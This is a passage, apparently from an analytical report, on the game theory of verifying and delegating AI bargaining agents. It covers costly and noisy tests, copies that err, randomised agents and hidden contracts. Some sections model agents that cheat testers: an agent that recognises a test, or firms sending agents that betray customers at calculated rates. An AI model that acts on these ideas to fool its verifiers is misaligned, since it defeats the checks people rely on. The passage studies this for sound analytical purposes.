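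Commitment also survives if observers can choose how closely to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a contest in which the second player can pay for a more or less precise signal of the first player's effort. If the first player is the favourite, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises and earns more than it would if its effort were visible for free.

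In the laboratory, commitment has kept more of its value than the equilibria without randomisation suggest. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite an experiment by Morgan and Várdy in which leaders kept their advantage when the cost of observing their move was low and lost it when the cost was high. Morgan and Várdy also found that, in theory, commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, because a follower who allows for mistakes has a reason to look.

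### How many counterparts need to see

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that Várdy's result without randomisation depends on an unrealistic assumption, that the follower is certain what the leader did even though it hasn't looked. In practice the follower will be a little unsure about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so looking has some value. The leader then has a reason to behave well in case the follower looks.

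Complete certainty is rare, but a small doubt justifies only a cheap test. A proposer who is 99% sure that the responder will refuse any offer below 6 would pay at most 5 cents for a test. That might cover a few automated runs of an agent, but not a programmer's time.

They also consider followers who don't choose whether to look. In their example, some followers see the leader's output and others don't, and the leader knows only the share who see it, p. Suppose the followers who can't see it expect a large output and so produce little. A leader that secretly chooses a normal output earns 6 from each follower who sees it and 10 from each who doesn't, for an average of 10 − 4p. Once p reaches 3/4, this is no more than the average of 7 from a large output, so the full commitment outcome is restored even though some followers can't see the output.

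If p is 2/3 or less, the equilibrium is the same as without commitment, and both firms earn 6. As p increases from 2/3 to 3/4, the leader randomises and its average profit rises from 6 to 7. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite experiments in which the first mover's advantage likewise grew, or at least didn't shrink, as the chance of being observed rose.

For Alice's firm, the corresponding share is 5/6. If at least five-sixths of customers test every agent and the firm can't tell which customers they are, it does best by being honest with everyone, so the rest can trust it without testing. But if each customer has to pay for the test, they would all rather leave the testing to others, and the market returns to the equilibrium with 7% betrayal.

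A threat in the 12-euro game needs far fewer observers. Suppose a responder can bind itself to a minimum of 6, and proposers who can't see whether it has done so offer 1. Binding gets it 6 from each proposer who can see and nothing from the rest, while staying unbound gets it 1 from everyone. Binding is therefore better once more than a sixth of proposers can see. Proposers who can't see can work this out too, so they should also offer 6.

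The responder needs fewer observers because it gains less by cheating. An output leader that fools its follower earns 3 more than one that keeps its word. A responder that fools a proposer into offering 6 earns the same as a bound responder, and being bound costs the responder 1 euro only when a proposer offers too little.

### Agents with unpredictable randomness

So far, a test has revealed exactly what the agent will do, but it can reveal only the odds if the agent uses random numbers that the tester can't reproduce. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this can make testing useless.

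In a slightly changed version of Alice's game, cooperation pays each side 20, betrayal moves 100 from Alice to the firm, and a test costs 2. Suppose the firm plans to send an agent that always cooperates. The firm would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing those odds. By the same reasoning, the firm can lower the cooperation rate to 83.3%, where Alice's expected gain from trusting reaches zero.

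At 85% Alice would still earn back the cost of the test. Below that she wouldn't, but once she has paid for it, she trusts the agent as long as she expects to gain anything from doing so. The firm therefore has no reason to stop at 85%. Alice foresees this and doesn't test. Without a test the firm would betray her, so she walks away.

Testing becomes useful again if Alice can trust the agent partially. Suppose she can use a more secure account, which lowers each side's gain from cooperation to 10 but limits any theft to 25, and the agent can't tell which account she has chosen. The firm now has a reason to make its agent more reliable. If the agent cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice will choose the secure account after a test, and the firm will earn less.

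In the resulting equilibrium with these numbers, the firm sends an agent that always betrays in 8% of cases and the 88% agent in the rest. Alice tests about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the secure account. She gains 3.4 on average and the firm gains about 17. A customer who can start with a small deposit or a limited contract therefore gets more out of testing than one who must trust an agent fully or not at all.

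This works only because the agent can't see how far Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the agent sees the tester's move before it acts, a test that reveals only odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides. Their proof covers agents that never choose an outcome worse for both sides, so it doesn't apply to a responder that refuses a low offer.

Unpredictable randomness also has an advantage, since it keeps passwords safe. The two business partners can work together again if one can simulate the other's agent but can't predict the random password it will generate.

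A responder can make its threat random by having its agent refuse low offers only some of the time. In the 12-euro game, if the agent refuses offers below 6 with probability 5/9, the break-even belief for a demand of 6, the proposer does equally well by offering 1 or 6. A slightly higher probability makes 6 the better offer. If a proposer offers 1 without testing the agent, the responder still has some chance of getting that euro.

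But a threat this finely balanced is hard to verify by running the agent. Suppose a proposer tries a low offer nine times and treats the share of refusals as the agent's true refusal probability. An agent that refuses with probability 5/9 will refuse fewer than five times in about 37% of such tests, and the proposer will then offer 1. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives an example of a commitment that would be ideal if the other side knew the exact odds, but loses all its value when they see only a limited number of draws. A responder that expects a short test should refuse low offers well over 5/9 of the time, or even always.

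### Getting the test done

The tested side can pay for the test, but it doesn't always gain from this. In Alice's original game, the firm earns 25 whether a test costs 15 or 1, so only Alice benefits from a cheaper test. The firm gains from a subsidy only if she would otherwise not test at all. For example, if a test costs 30, she walks away. If the firm pays 12 of that, her cost falls to 18 and she tests five times in six. The firm then spends 10 per deal on average and keeps 15 of its 25, while Alice gains 2.5.

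A subsidy can also lead to a poor test because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, the tester will be tempted to put in less effort than it should and keep some of the money. A firm can reduce this problem by providing a ready-made test environment instead of cash.

Publishing the results spreads the cost of a test. If 100 customers deal with the same agent, a test that costs 7 works out to 0.07 per customer. But each customer would rather wait for someone else to pay, so they need to agree on who will. The firm could publish its own results, but without independent evidence, customers have no more reason to believe them than any other announcement.

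Customers can also share a tester they all trust. If it tests a little more than five-sixths of the agents, chosen at random and without warning, the firm does best to be honest every time. At 7 per test, this costs about 5.8 per deal, so a customer keeps about 19.2, compared with the 16.25 that Alice gets by deciding for herself whether to test. She can't achieve this alone because once she expects the firm to be honest, she is tempted to skip the test. The tester must therefore commit to its testing rate, and customers should pay it per test rather than per cheat caught, since there should be hardly any cheats to catch.

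Partners who deal with each other repeatedly may test each other less over time. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as a way to avoid the cost of always monitoring a partner. In its simulations, this trust can evolve in a wide range of games, and it raises cooperation when the temptation to cheat is high.

In the 12-euro game, a bound responder has more reason to pay for a test than the proposer does. Suppose a test costs 2 euros and the proposer thinks 30% of responders who demand 6 are bound. The test is worth 1.20 euros to the proposer, so it offers 1 without testing, and a bound responder gets nothing. If the bound responder pays for the test, it gets 6 and keeps 4 after the cost.

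An unbound responder could also pay, hoping the proposer will take the payment as proof and skip the test. If the 2 euros are non-refundable and the proposer runs the test with probability s, this responder expects s + 6(1 − s) − 2 = 4 − 5s. It can get 1 by staying quiet, so bluffing leaves it worse off if the proposer tests more than three times in five. Skipping the test saves the proposer no money, because the responder has already paid for it.

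## How much error a check can bear

A check can be wrong even when it takes no effort. A reader may misunderstand the code, or a copy of the agent may accept an offer that the agent itself would refuse. In theory, even a check that is right 99% of the time can be useless, depending on how sure the other side was before checking.

### A report that the follower ignores

Bagwell (1992), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, which a journal published in 1995, asked what happens to a leader's advantage when the follower sees the leader's choice with occasional errors. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs from Bagwell's own example. The example works like the earlier one with two firms, but the profits are different (the leader's come first):

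| | Follower: normal | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Leader: large | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |

The leader earns 1 more from a normal output than from a large one, whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is again a small output if the leader's is large and a normal output if the leader's is normal. The leader therefore earns 5 if the follower sees its choice perfectly and 4 if the follower sees nothing.

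Now suppose the follower gets a free report that is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always chooses a large output. In such an equilibrium, the follower would already be certain that the output was large before the report arrived, so it would treat a report of "normal" as an error and produce little anyway. The leader would then do better by switching to a normal output and earning 6.

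If the follower is instead certain that the output is normal, it dismisses a report of "large" and produces normally. The leader would then earn 3 from a large output and 4 from a normal one, so it chooses the normal one. This is the only equilibrium without randomisation, and the leader earns no more in it than if nobody could see its output.

The argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times. Bagwell proved that if every choice can produce every report, and the follower has a single best reply to each choice, the equilibria without randomisation are the same as when both sides move at once. A small fee for looking at the choice destroys commitment for the same reason.

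### Leaving the follower in some doubt

Van Damme and Hurkens's reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose the leader chooses a large output 99% of the time and the report is wrong 1% of the time. In 10,000 games, the follower receives a false report of "normal" in 99 of the 9,900 games with a large output, and a true one in 99 of the 100 games with a normal output. A report of "normal" is therefore right half the time. The follower gains 1 from the right reply in either case, so it is indifferent between the two replies. A report of "large" is right 9,801 times out of 9,802, so the follower acts on it.

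The follower is indifferent after a report of "normal", so it is willing to respond with a normal output about 51% of the time. This is just often enough to keep the leader willing to randomise. If the leader cheats by choosing a normal output, it gains 1 but loses 2 whenever this causes the follower to produce normally. Cheating raises the chance of a "normal" report from 1% to 99%, so it raises the chance that the follower produces normally by 0.98 × 0.51, or about one half. The expected loss is therefore about 1, which equals the gain.

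When the error rate is ε, the leader chooses a large output with probability 1 − ε, and the follower responds to "normal" by choosing a normal output with probability 1/(2 − 4ε).

| Report is wrong | Leader chooses large | Follower acts on "normal" | Leader's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 51% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 63% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 4.67 |
| 25% | 75% | 100% | 4.50 |

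As errors become rarer, the outcome approaches full commitment. It also holds up well when errors are common, but only to a point. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium needs a report that is right at least 75% of the time. Below that, cheating pays even if the follower acts on every report. (A report that is wrong at least 75% of the time works too, because the follower can read it backwards.)

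The two results differ in one assumption. Bagwell's conclusion requires the follower to be certain of the leader's choice before it sees the report. Van Damme and Hurkens allow the leader to be slightly unpredictable, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the report. Bagwell also found the equilibria with randomisation in this example, so they disagree about which equilibrium to expect.

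Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing between equilibria that picks the one near full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less convinced. In the no-commitment equilibrium, either side would lose by changing its behaviour alone, but in the one near full commitment, the leader is indifferent between the actions it randomises over and has no positive reason to mix them in the right proportions.

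Oechssler and Schlag studied several models in which players gradually adopt whatever works. In almost all of them, play could settle on no commitment. In one large class of models, this was the only long-run outcome if random experimentation was rare and the population was larger than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, that means more than 100 players. Only one model always led to commitment. It assumed that players respond optimally to what the whole population is currently doing, and Oechssler and Schlag thought this required players to know more than is realistic.

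Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, with more than two players, small errors usually leave at least one of the error-free outcomes nearly unchanged. But this result requires that payoffs not tie by coincidence, and ties are common in bargaining. In the 12-euro game, for example, a demand of 10 leaves the proposer indifferent between agreement and an impasse.

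### Leaders with different circumstances

The follower can also be in doubt because the leader has private information. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, added this to Bagwell's model. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, the follower can then predict what each type of leader will do, but not which type it faces. It therefore learns something from the report even if no leader randomises. Maggi found that when errors are rare, the outcome must be close to full commitment, except possibly for a range of types that all make the same choice. The follower can't use the report to tell those types apart.

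Suppose that in Bagwell's example, 5% of leaders lack the capacity for a large output and another 5% have machinery that can't produce less. The other 90% are free to choose. Whatever they choose, between 5% and 95% of all leaders produce a large output.

Suppose all the free leaders choose a large output, so that 9,500 out of 10,000 leaders do. A report with a 1% error rate wrongly labels 95 of them "normal" and correctly labels 495 of the other 500 "normal", so the follower should believe the report. A free leader expects 4.98 from a large output and 4.02 from a normal one, so it always chooses the large one. This restores commitment without any randomisation, and no other equilibrium exists.

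With a 10% error rate, a report of "normal" would be wrong 950 times and right only 450 times, so the follower would ignore it. In this example, a report is worth acting on only if errors are rarer than the exceptions it is meant to catch. Oechssler and Schlag also cite work by Adolph in which players' mistakes restore commitment, as mistakes also do when there is a fee for looking.

### Wrong signals in the laboratory

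In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, created the same incentives and equilibria as Bagwell's example. The leader earned 4.80 marks with successful commitment and 3.20 without it.

In the sessions with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope. A participant then drew one of 100 numbered chips, and the experimenters wrote the leader's supposed choice on the outside. In the 1% version, they wrote the wrong choice if the chip was number 100, and in the 10% version if it was 91 to 100. The follower read the outside of the envelope and made a decision before looking inside. Nobody met the same partner twice.

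The table shows how many leaders made the commitment choice, which corresponds to a large output:

| Round | No errors (of 20) | 1% errors (of 20) | 10% errors (of 20) | 10% errors, longer session (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | | | | 8 |
| 7 | | | | 8 |
| 8 | | | | 9 |
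| 9 | | | | 9 |
| 10 | | | | 9 |

At a 10% error rate, most leaders began as Bagwell's result predicts, but they moved towards commitment as they gained experience. In the last three rounds of the longer session, the same two people made every choice against commitment. They said afterwards that choosing this way seemed less risky.

The group with no errors ended with fewer committed leaders than the group with 1% errors, but this doesn't mean that errors help. Huck and Müller thought the students in the error-free group had understood the game by the second round and then got bored, though some may have wanted to be fair.

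Followers mostly believed what was written on the envelope. In the sessions with errors, the round-by-round counts show that they went against a report of commitment in only 16 of 208 cases, or 8%. (The paper's text gives 16 of 212, but this divides by the number of leaders who chose commitment instead of the number of reports of commitment.) In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers would have gone against every such report.

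The leaders' choices fit van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium better than the followers' choices do. In that equilibrium, followers who get a report of no commitment should still often respond as if the leader had committed, 49% of the time at a 1% error rate and 37.5% at 10%. The tables show that they did so in only 4 of 18 cases at the 1% rate and 10 of 84 at 10%. Huck and Müller could not reject the equilibrium for experienced players, but they tested it on the final two rounds, which contained only five reports of no commitment. The experiment is good evidence that commitment can work despite errors in the report, but followers may simply have trusted a fairly reliable report rather than played the equilibrium.

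The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), describes four versions of the game instead of three. Its abstract still reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players but no longer mentions support for the rival equilibrium. In a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller considered whether followers had given way just because they knew the leader had moved first, and concluded that the accuracy of the signal explained the results.

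Huck and Müller chose payoffs that limited the role of fairness, which is harder to do in bargaining. *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) reports a market experiment in which followers saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. Followers who saw a leader exploit its advantage produced slightly more than was best for themselves, apparently to punish it, and leaders held back.

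### When the offer itself is unclear

The errors so far have concerned a commitment, but in bargaining one side may also misread the offer. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives the example of a factory that decides how much to pollute and a regulator that sees the emissions imperfectly and can shut the factory down. A long contract can pose the same problem if the signer isn't sure how a court will interpret it.

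In the basic model, a claimant takes a share x of a surplus worth 1, and the responder sees x plus a random error. If the responder accepts, it gets 1 − x, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The claimant can take more than 1, in which case accepting leaves the responder worse off than refusing.

Suppose the claimant takes 0.9. In equilibrium the responder knows this and accepts however bad the offer looks, since 0.1 is better than nothing. But if the responder always accepts, the claimant will take more than 1. The same problem rules out every other claim below 1, so in any equilibrium with deals the claimant takes exactly 1. The responder is then indifferent, and so willing to refuse when the claim looks too large. It has to refuse sometimes, because otherwise the claimant would take more. Some deals therefore fail even though each side knows the other's preferences and the responder has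 correctly inferred the offer.

In the equilibrium with the most deals, the responder accepts any claim that appears to be below a certain cutoff. The cutoff must make 1 the claimant's best choice. If the claimant takes slightly more, it gains that amount whenever the responder accepts, but it also makes a refusal more likely. At a claim of 1, the two effects balance when the chance of acceptance equals the rate at which that chance falls as the claim rises. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this condition gives:

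| Typical error (standard deviation, as a share of the surplus) | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 38% |

(Wolitzky's text gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but the paper's own equation gives it for a standard deviation of 0.5.)

Small errors therefore cause few failures, and the risk disappears as observation becomes perfect. In another equilibrium, the claimant always asks for too much and the responder always refuses. Wolitzky sets this equilibrium aside, partly because it does not lead to the usual outcome as errors vanish, but acknowledges that some reasonable changes to the model favour other equilibria.

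Only the claimant loses from unclear offers, since the responder gets nothing on average either way, so the claimant has good reason to pay for clarity. Announcing that the claim is modest doesn't help, because the announcement is cheap talk. A visible payment helps if it is large enough to compensate the responder for the worst claim that could be hidden in the offer. When the two sides take turns making offers, each does better if its own offers are clear and the other side's are not. Wolitzky suggests that a firm might benefit from having skilled lawyers and a chief executive too busy to read counter-offers closely.

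In a repeated relationship, if both sides see the signal and it is accurate enough, the responder can get a positive share by refusing claims that appear to cross a line. Both sides know when the responder has let an apparent violation pass, and the threat of lasting conflict gives it a reason to refuse. If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant can't tell whether the responder is enforcing the line. Wolitzky shows that the claimant then takes everything for a large class of strategies, though refusals can become rare if both sides are patient. Two parties that expect to deal again may therefore want a check whose result they both see.

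### A copy that is right 99% or 90% of the time

Suppose the proposer in the 12-euro game can run a copy of the responder's agent for free. The run indicates whether the agent is bound to its stated minimum, but the result can be wrong, with the same probability whether or not the agent is bound.

If the copy is right 99% of the time, a result of "bound" multiplies the odds that the agent is bound by 99. If it is right 90% of the time, the result multiplies them by 9. A proposer that starts with a 30% belief that the agent is bound has odds of 3 to 7. A result of "bound" raises that belief to 98% with the 99% accurate copy and to 79% with the 90% accurate one. Both are well above the 56% needed to concede to a demand of 6.

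The table shows how likely the proposer must think it is, before the check, that the agent is bound, if a result of "bound" is to make conceding worthwhile:

| Demand | No check | Copy right 90% of the time | Copy right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 78% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 89% | 47% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fairly unreliable check can be enough to support a moderate demand, but a doubtful proposer will not concede to a demand of 10 if the check might be wrong.

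The proposer should also sometimes disbelieve a result of "unbound". With a demand of 6 and a copy that is right 90% of the time, it should ignore that result if it was already more than 92% sure that the agent was bound. For the better copy, the threshold is 99.2%. A proposer that is nearly certain beforehand therefore ignores the check, as in Bagwell's argument.

The consequences are milder for the responder than for Bagwell's leader. If the proposer ignores the check and always offers 6 euros, bound and unbound responders both get 6, so neither has a reason to cheat. If the proposer acts on the check, a bound responder expects 5.94 euros with the better copy and 5.40 with the worse one, while an unbound responder expects 1.05 and 1.50. The responder does better bound as long as the copy is wrong less than 5/11 (about 45%) of the time.

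Errors still destroy some deals. When the copy wrongly shows that a bound agent is unbound, the proposer offers €1, the agent refuses, and the proposer gets €2 instead of €6. If the proposer believes there is a 30% chance that the agent is bound, a free check is worth €1.20 to the proposer when the copy is always right, €1.15 when it is right 99% of the time, and €0.73 when it is right 90% of the time.

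An accuracy figure has to cover the whole conclusion, not just each answer. A proposer may want to know how the agent would respond to all thirteen possible offers. If the copy gets each response right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all thirteen right only 88% of the time. At 90% per response, that falls to 25%.

Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. If a copy is right 90% of the time, the majority result is wrong 2.8% of the time with three runs and 0.9% with five. But if the copy has different instructions from the deployed agent, every run may repeat the same mistake. These calculations also don't cover an unbound agent that can recognise the test, since the copy could be wrong about that agent every time.

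## Instructions and side agreements the other side cannot see

Checking an agent's instructions is useful only if the agent then bargains under them. Economists have studied a human version of this problem, in which a principal hires a delegate to bargain under a contract the other side can't see. An AI agent's instructions correspond to that contract, and editing them after the other side has checked them corresponds to renegotiating it. A human delegate has to agree to a new contract, but a principal can usually edit an AI agent's instructions without the agent's agreement. Commitments that hold in the economists' models may therefore be weaker for AI agents.

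### A contract that the proposer can read

Suppose the responder in the 12-euro game hires a delegate to answer the offer. The contract pays the delegate 1 euro for refusing an offer below 9 or accepting an offer of 9 or more, and nothing otherwise. If the proposer reads this contract and nobody can change it, the proposer offers 9, because it keeps 3 euros that way and gets only 2 by offering less. The responder keeps 8 euros after paying the delegate, instead of the 1 euro it would get by bargaining for itself.

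The responder would still rather accept 1 euro than get nothing. The contract works because someone else now gives the answer, and that person earns more by refusing.

A firm can do the same with a manager. In the earlier example with fees for looking, two firms earn 6 each if both choose a normal output, but a firm that visibly commits to a large output earns 7 because its rival cuts back. The owner can make this commitment by showing the rival a contract that pays the manager only for a large output.

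### Why hiding the contract removes the commitment

If the rival can't see the manager's contract, the owner, like a leader whose output nobody can see, does better with a normal output whatever the rival does. The owner therefore pays the manager to produce normally. The rival expects this, and both firms earn 6, as they would without a manager.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that this holds generally for Nash equilibrium outcomes. If the other side's plan can't depend on the contract, the principal's best contract makes the delegate do what the principal would have done against that plan. So a hidden contract can't change the outcome of a game that has only one Nash equilibrium.

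The argument requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, such as getting them to work hard when nobody is watching. It also requires the principal and the delegate to have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected most real contracts to fall short of these conditions. When they do, terms adopted purely to motivate the delegate or to share risk can also commit the delegate.

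A car dealer who can't tell how hard a salesperson works might pay commission only on the part of the price above €10,000, so the salesperson gains nothing from a sale at €10,000. A buyer who knows that such commissions are normal in the trade can work this out without seeing the contract. The dealer also has a reason to keep the commission even if no buyer sees it, whereas the owner of the firm had no reason to reward a large output in secret.

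### When the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract

The 12-euro game has several Nash equilibria. In one, the responder plans to refuse anything below 9, so the proposer offers 9. An unbound responder that bargains for itself would not carry out this plan if offered less, but a delegate whose contract pays it to refuse would. Katz's result therefore allows hidden contracts to affect the outcome when one side moves after the other.

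Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explore this with a simpler ultimatum game. The proposer either offers $1 and keeps $5, or offers $5 and keeps $1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder can play for itself or hire a delegate at a total cost of less than $4. The proposer can see whether there is a delegate, but not whether the contract is *tough* (the delegate refuses $1) or *weak* (the delegate accepts either offer).

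Offering $5 earns the proposer $1 for certain. Offering $1 earns it $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one. The two offers are therefore equally good for the proposer when it believes the delegate is tough with probability 4/5. There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because a proposer who met a delegate would think a weak contract likely enough to offer only $1. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, the contract is tough at least four times in five, and the proposer offers $5.

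Koçkesen and Ok think the second kind is more reasonable. A responder that pays for a weak delegate and then gets $1 is worse off than if it had played for itself. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the responder expects to gain from hiring one, which points to a tough contract. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*. It runs into formal difficulties in delegation games, so Koçkesen and Ok prove their general result with a different restriction on what players may believe after a surprise. They also assume that nobody can renegotiate the contract.

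The inference is fragile, however. Once the proposer offers $5 to anyone with a delegate, a weak contract earns the responder as much as a tough one. If the proposer offers $1 by mistake, the weak contract earns $1 more than the tough one. The responder therefore has no reason to write the tough contract that the proposer assumes is in place. The inference also depends on the delegate having no other use. If most firms hire negotiators to save time, a proposer learns little from meeting one.

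The other side may not know who is making the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could hand the decision to a third person and send responders an unverifiable message about it. A significant share of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it.

If both sides can sign hidden contracts, theory rules out very few outcomes. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) proves that any Nash equilibrium outcome can then occur, provided it gives each player more than the other player could limit them to. In the 12-euro game, this means any offer from 1 to 9 euros can occur.

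### Incentives, repetition and the chance of being seen

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) analysed an ultimatum game in which delegation can help even if the other side doesn't observe it. They found that the benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to see the arrangement. The 12-euro game helps show why each could matter.

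A responder can instruct a delegate how to answer every offer, or leave the choice to the delegate and set their pay so that refusal is worthwhile. A delegate who receives a tenth of whatever the responder gets will accept an offer of 1 euro, because 10 cents is better than nothing. This contract gives the delegate a stake in the result but no more reason than the responder has to refuse a low offer.

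When the two sides bargain repeatedly, the other side can learn about a hidden contract from its effects, much as it learns about a reputation. But in the last deal, a delegate under a fixed contract would still refuse a low offer, while a responder with only a reputation to protect would accept it.

Suppose the responder pays a delegate 1 euro to insist on 6, and the proposer sees the contract with probability p. If the proposer offers 1 whenever it doesn't see the contract, the responder expects 6p − 1. This is more than the 1 euro it would get without a delegate if p is above 1/3. The threshold was 1/6 for a commitment that costs nothing, so the 1 euro fee doubles it.

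### Rewriting a contract after showing it

A proposer who has read a genuine contract still has to consider whether the responder and the delegate will keep to it. Suppose the proposer offers 1 euro despite the contract that pays the delegate 1 euro to refuse anything below 9. If the delegate refuses, it earns its fee and the responder loses 1 euro. But the responder can promise the delegate 1.50 euros to accept instead. The delegate then earns 50 cents more, and the responder loses only 50 cents because it receives the proposer's euro, so both prefer the new contract. A proposer who foresees this ignores the original contract and offers 1 euro.

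In the two-firm example, the rival reads the manager's contract and cuts its output. If the manager hasn't started production, the owner and the manager can then switch to a normal output, raise the firm's profit from 7 to 10 and share the difference. A rival who expects this won't cut its output. The responder's threat is less vulnerable to this problem, since nobody gains by rewriting it after the proposer has offered 9.

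Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that a contract has no strategic effect if the parties to it can freely rewrite it, even if the other side saw the original. A commitment can survive only if something hinders rewriting. The obstacle they study is that one party to the contract can't see what the other side has done.

We can adapt their idea to the 12-euro game by having the responder buy insurance against an impasse. The responder pays the insurer €0.50 if there is a deal and receives €5 from it if there isn't. It therefore refuses an offer of €5, which would leave it with €4.50, but accepts €6, which leaves it with €5.50. A proposer who expects such a policy offers €6, and the insurer collects €0.50.

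Suppose the proposer offers €1 instead. If the insurer can see the offer, it can pay the responder €4.50 to accept. The responder then has €5.50 instead of €5, and the insurer saves €0.50, so they rewrite the contract and the threat to refuse is no longer credible. But if the insurer can't see the offer, it has no reason to believe a responder who claims to have been offered only €1 and asks for €4.50 to accept, because a responder offered €6 would like to make the same request. The insurer expects the offer to be €6 and declines to pay, so the responder refuses the €1.

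The insurer must also be unable to determine later what the offer was. Otherwise the two could agree on a payment that applies only if the offer was 1. Gerratana and Koçkesen note that their result fails in that case.

The insurer must also be willing to risk a loss. If it insisted on coming out at least 50 cents ahead whatever happened, the responder would have to pay it more than 5 euros after a deal to make refusing an offer of 5 worthwhile. That would leave the responder less than 1 euro from an offer of 6, which is worse than having no contract. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's own example, a cautious third party takes only part of the gain, because the proposer has just two possible offers and they are far apart.

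Their results for ultimatum bargaining depend on the kind of contract:

| Contract between responder and third party | Whom the split can favour |
|---|---|
| Visible to the proposer, cannot be rewritten | Responder |
| Hidden from the proposer, cannot be rewritten | Either |
| Can be rewritten, third party sees the offer | Proposer |
| Hidden and can be rewritten, third party never learns the offer | Either |

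*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008), an earlier version of the work, credits Katz with first showing that a contract of the last kind can work in ultimatum bargaining. It also shows that such a contract fails in a similar-looking game. Two players choose A or B, one after the other, and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose A, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed.

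The second player would like to commit to B whatever the first does. As principal, it hires a delegate who collects the second player's payoff and pays the principal 2 if the delegate chooses B, or at least 3 if the delegate chooses A. Suppose the first player chooses A. The delegate would lose 2 by choosing B, so it offers the principal a flat 2.5 to be free to choose either option. The principal can't see the first player's move but accepts because 2.5 is more than the 2 it would otherwise get. The delegate then chooses A and loses only 1.5. Unlike the insured responder, who was asking for money and might have been lying, this delegate offers the principal more money whatever the first player did.

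Other obstacles to rewriting a contract can also preserve some commitment. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, consider a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Renegotiating takes time, and the delay preserves some of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a union to deter a competitor. Before the two can renegotiate, the firm learns something the union doesn't know, and this can be enough to keep the competitor out.

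*Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) presents a contract that eliminates the threat of renegotiation in a standard principal-agent model. It keeps certain messages private during renegotiation but makes them verifiable when the parties carry out the contract. This protects the contract's incentives for the agent, which is a different task from convincing an outside bargainer that a threat will stand.

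### What people infer from a delegate

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in an ultimatum experiment. The proposer's share rose in the treatments where the proposer used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. Commitment doesn't explain the gain, because proposers weren't using the delegate to commit themselves.

In the treatment where the responder used a delegate on terms the proposer could not see, the responder's share fell. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the opposite inference reasonable, but the proposers' view may be sensible. A low offer can insult a responder into refusing, while a hired delegate has less reason to take it personally. A responder that secretly orders its delegate to be tough may therefore receive lower offers, which the delegate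 then refuses.

*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) studied a game in which an agent with no stake in the result made the offer on the proposer's instructions. The proposer could fix the offer, suggest one, or set a maximum or a minimum. Responders knew which kind of instruction the agent had received, but not the number in it, and the lowest offers they would accept were similar for every kind. A maximum or minimum influenced the agents' offers much as a suggestion did, even when the limit wasn't binding. A principal that sets a high maximum as a safety margin may therefore end up with a higher offer than it wanted.

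Strict limits can also cause talks to fail. The same paper describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which buyers and sellers had private information about what a deal was worth. Talks failed 6% of the time when they bargained face to face and roughly 15% of the time when one side sent an agent it could instruct only once. It made little difference whether the agent earned a fixed fee or a commission. Principals set tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee, and the limits were the main cause of the failures.

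### Choosing to be hard to predict

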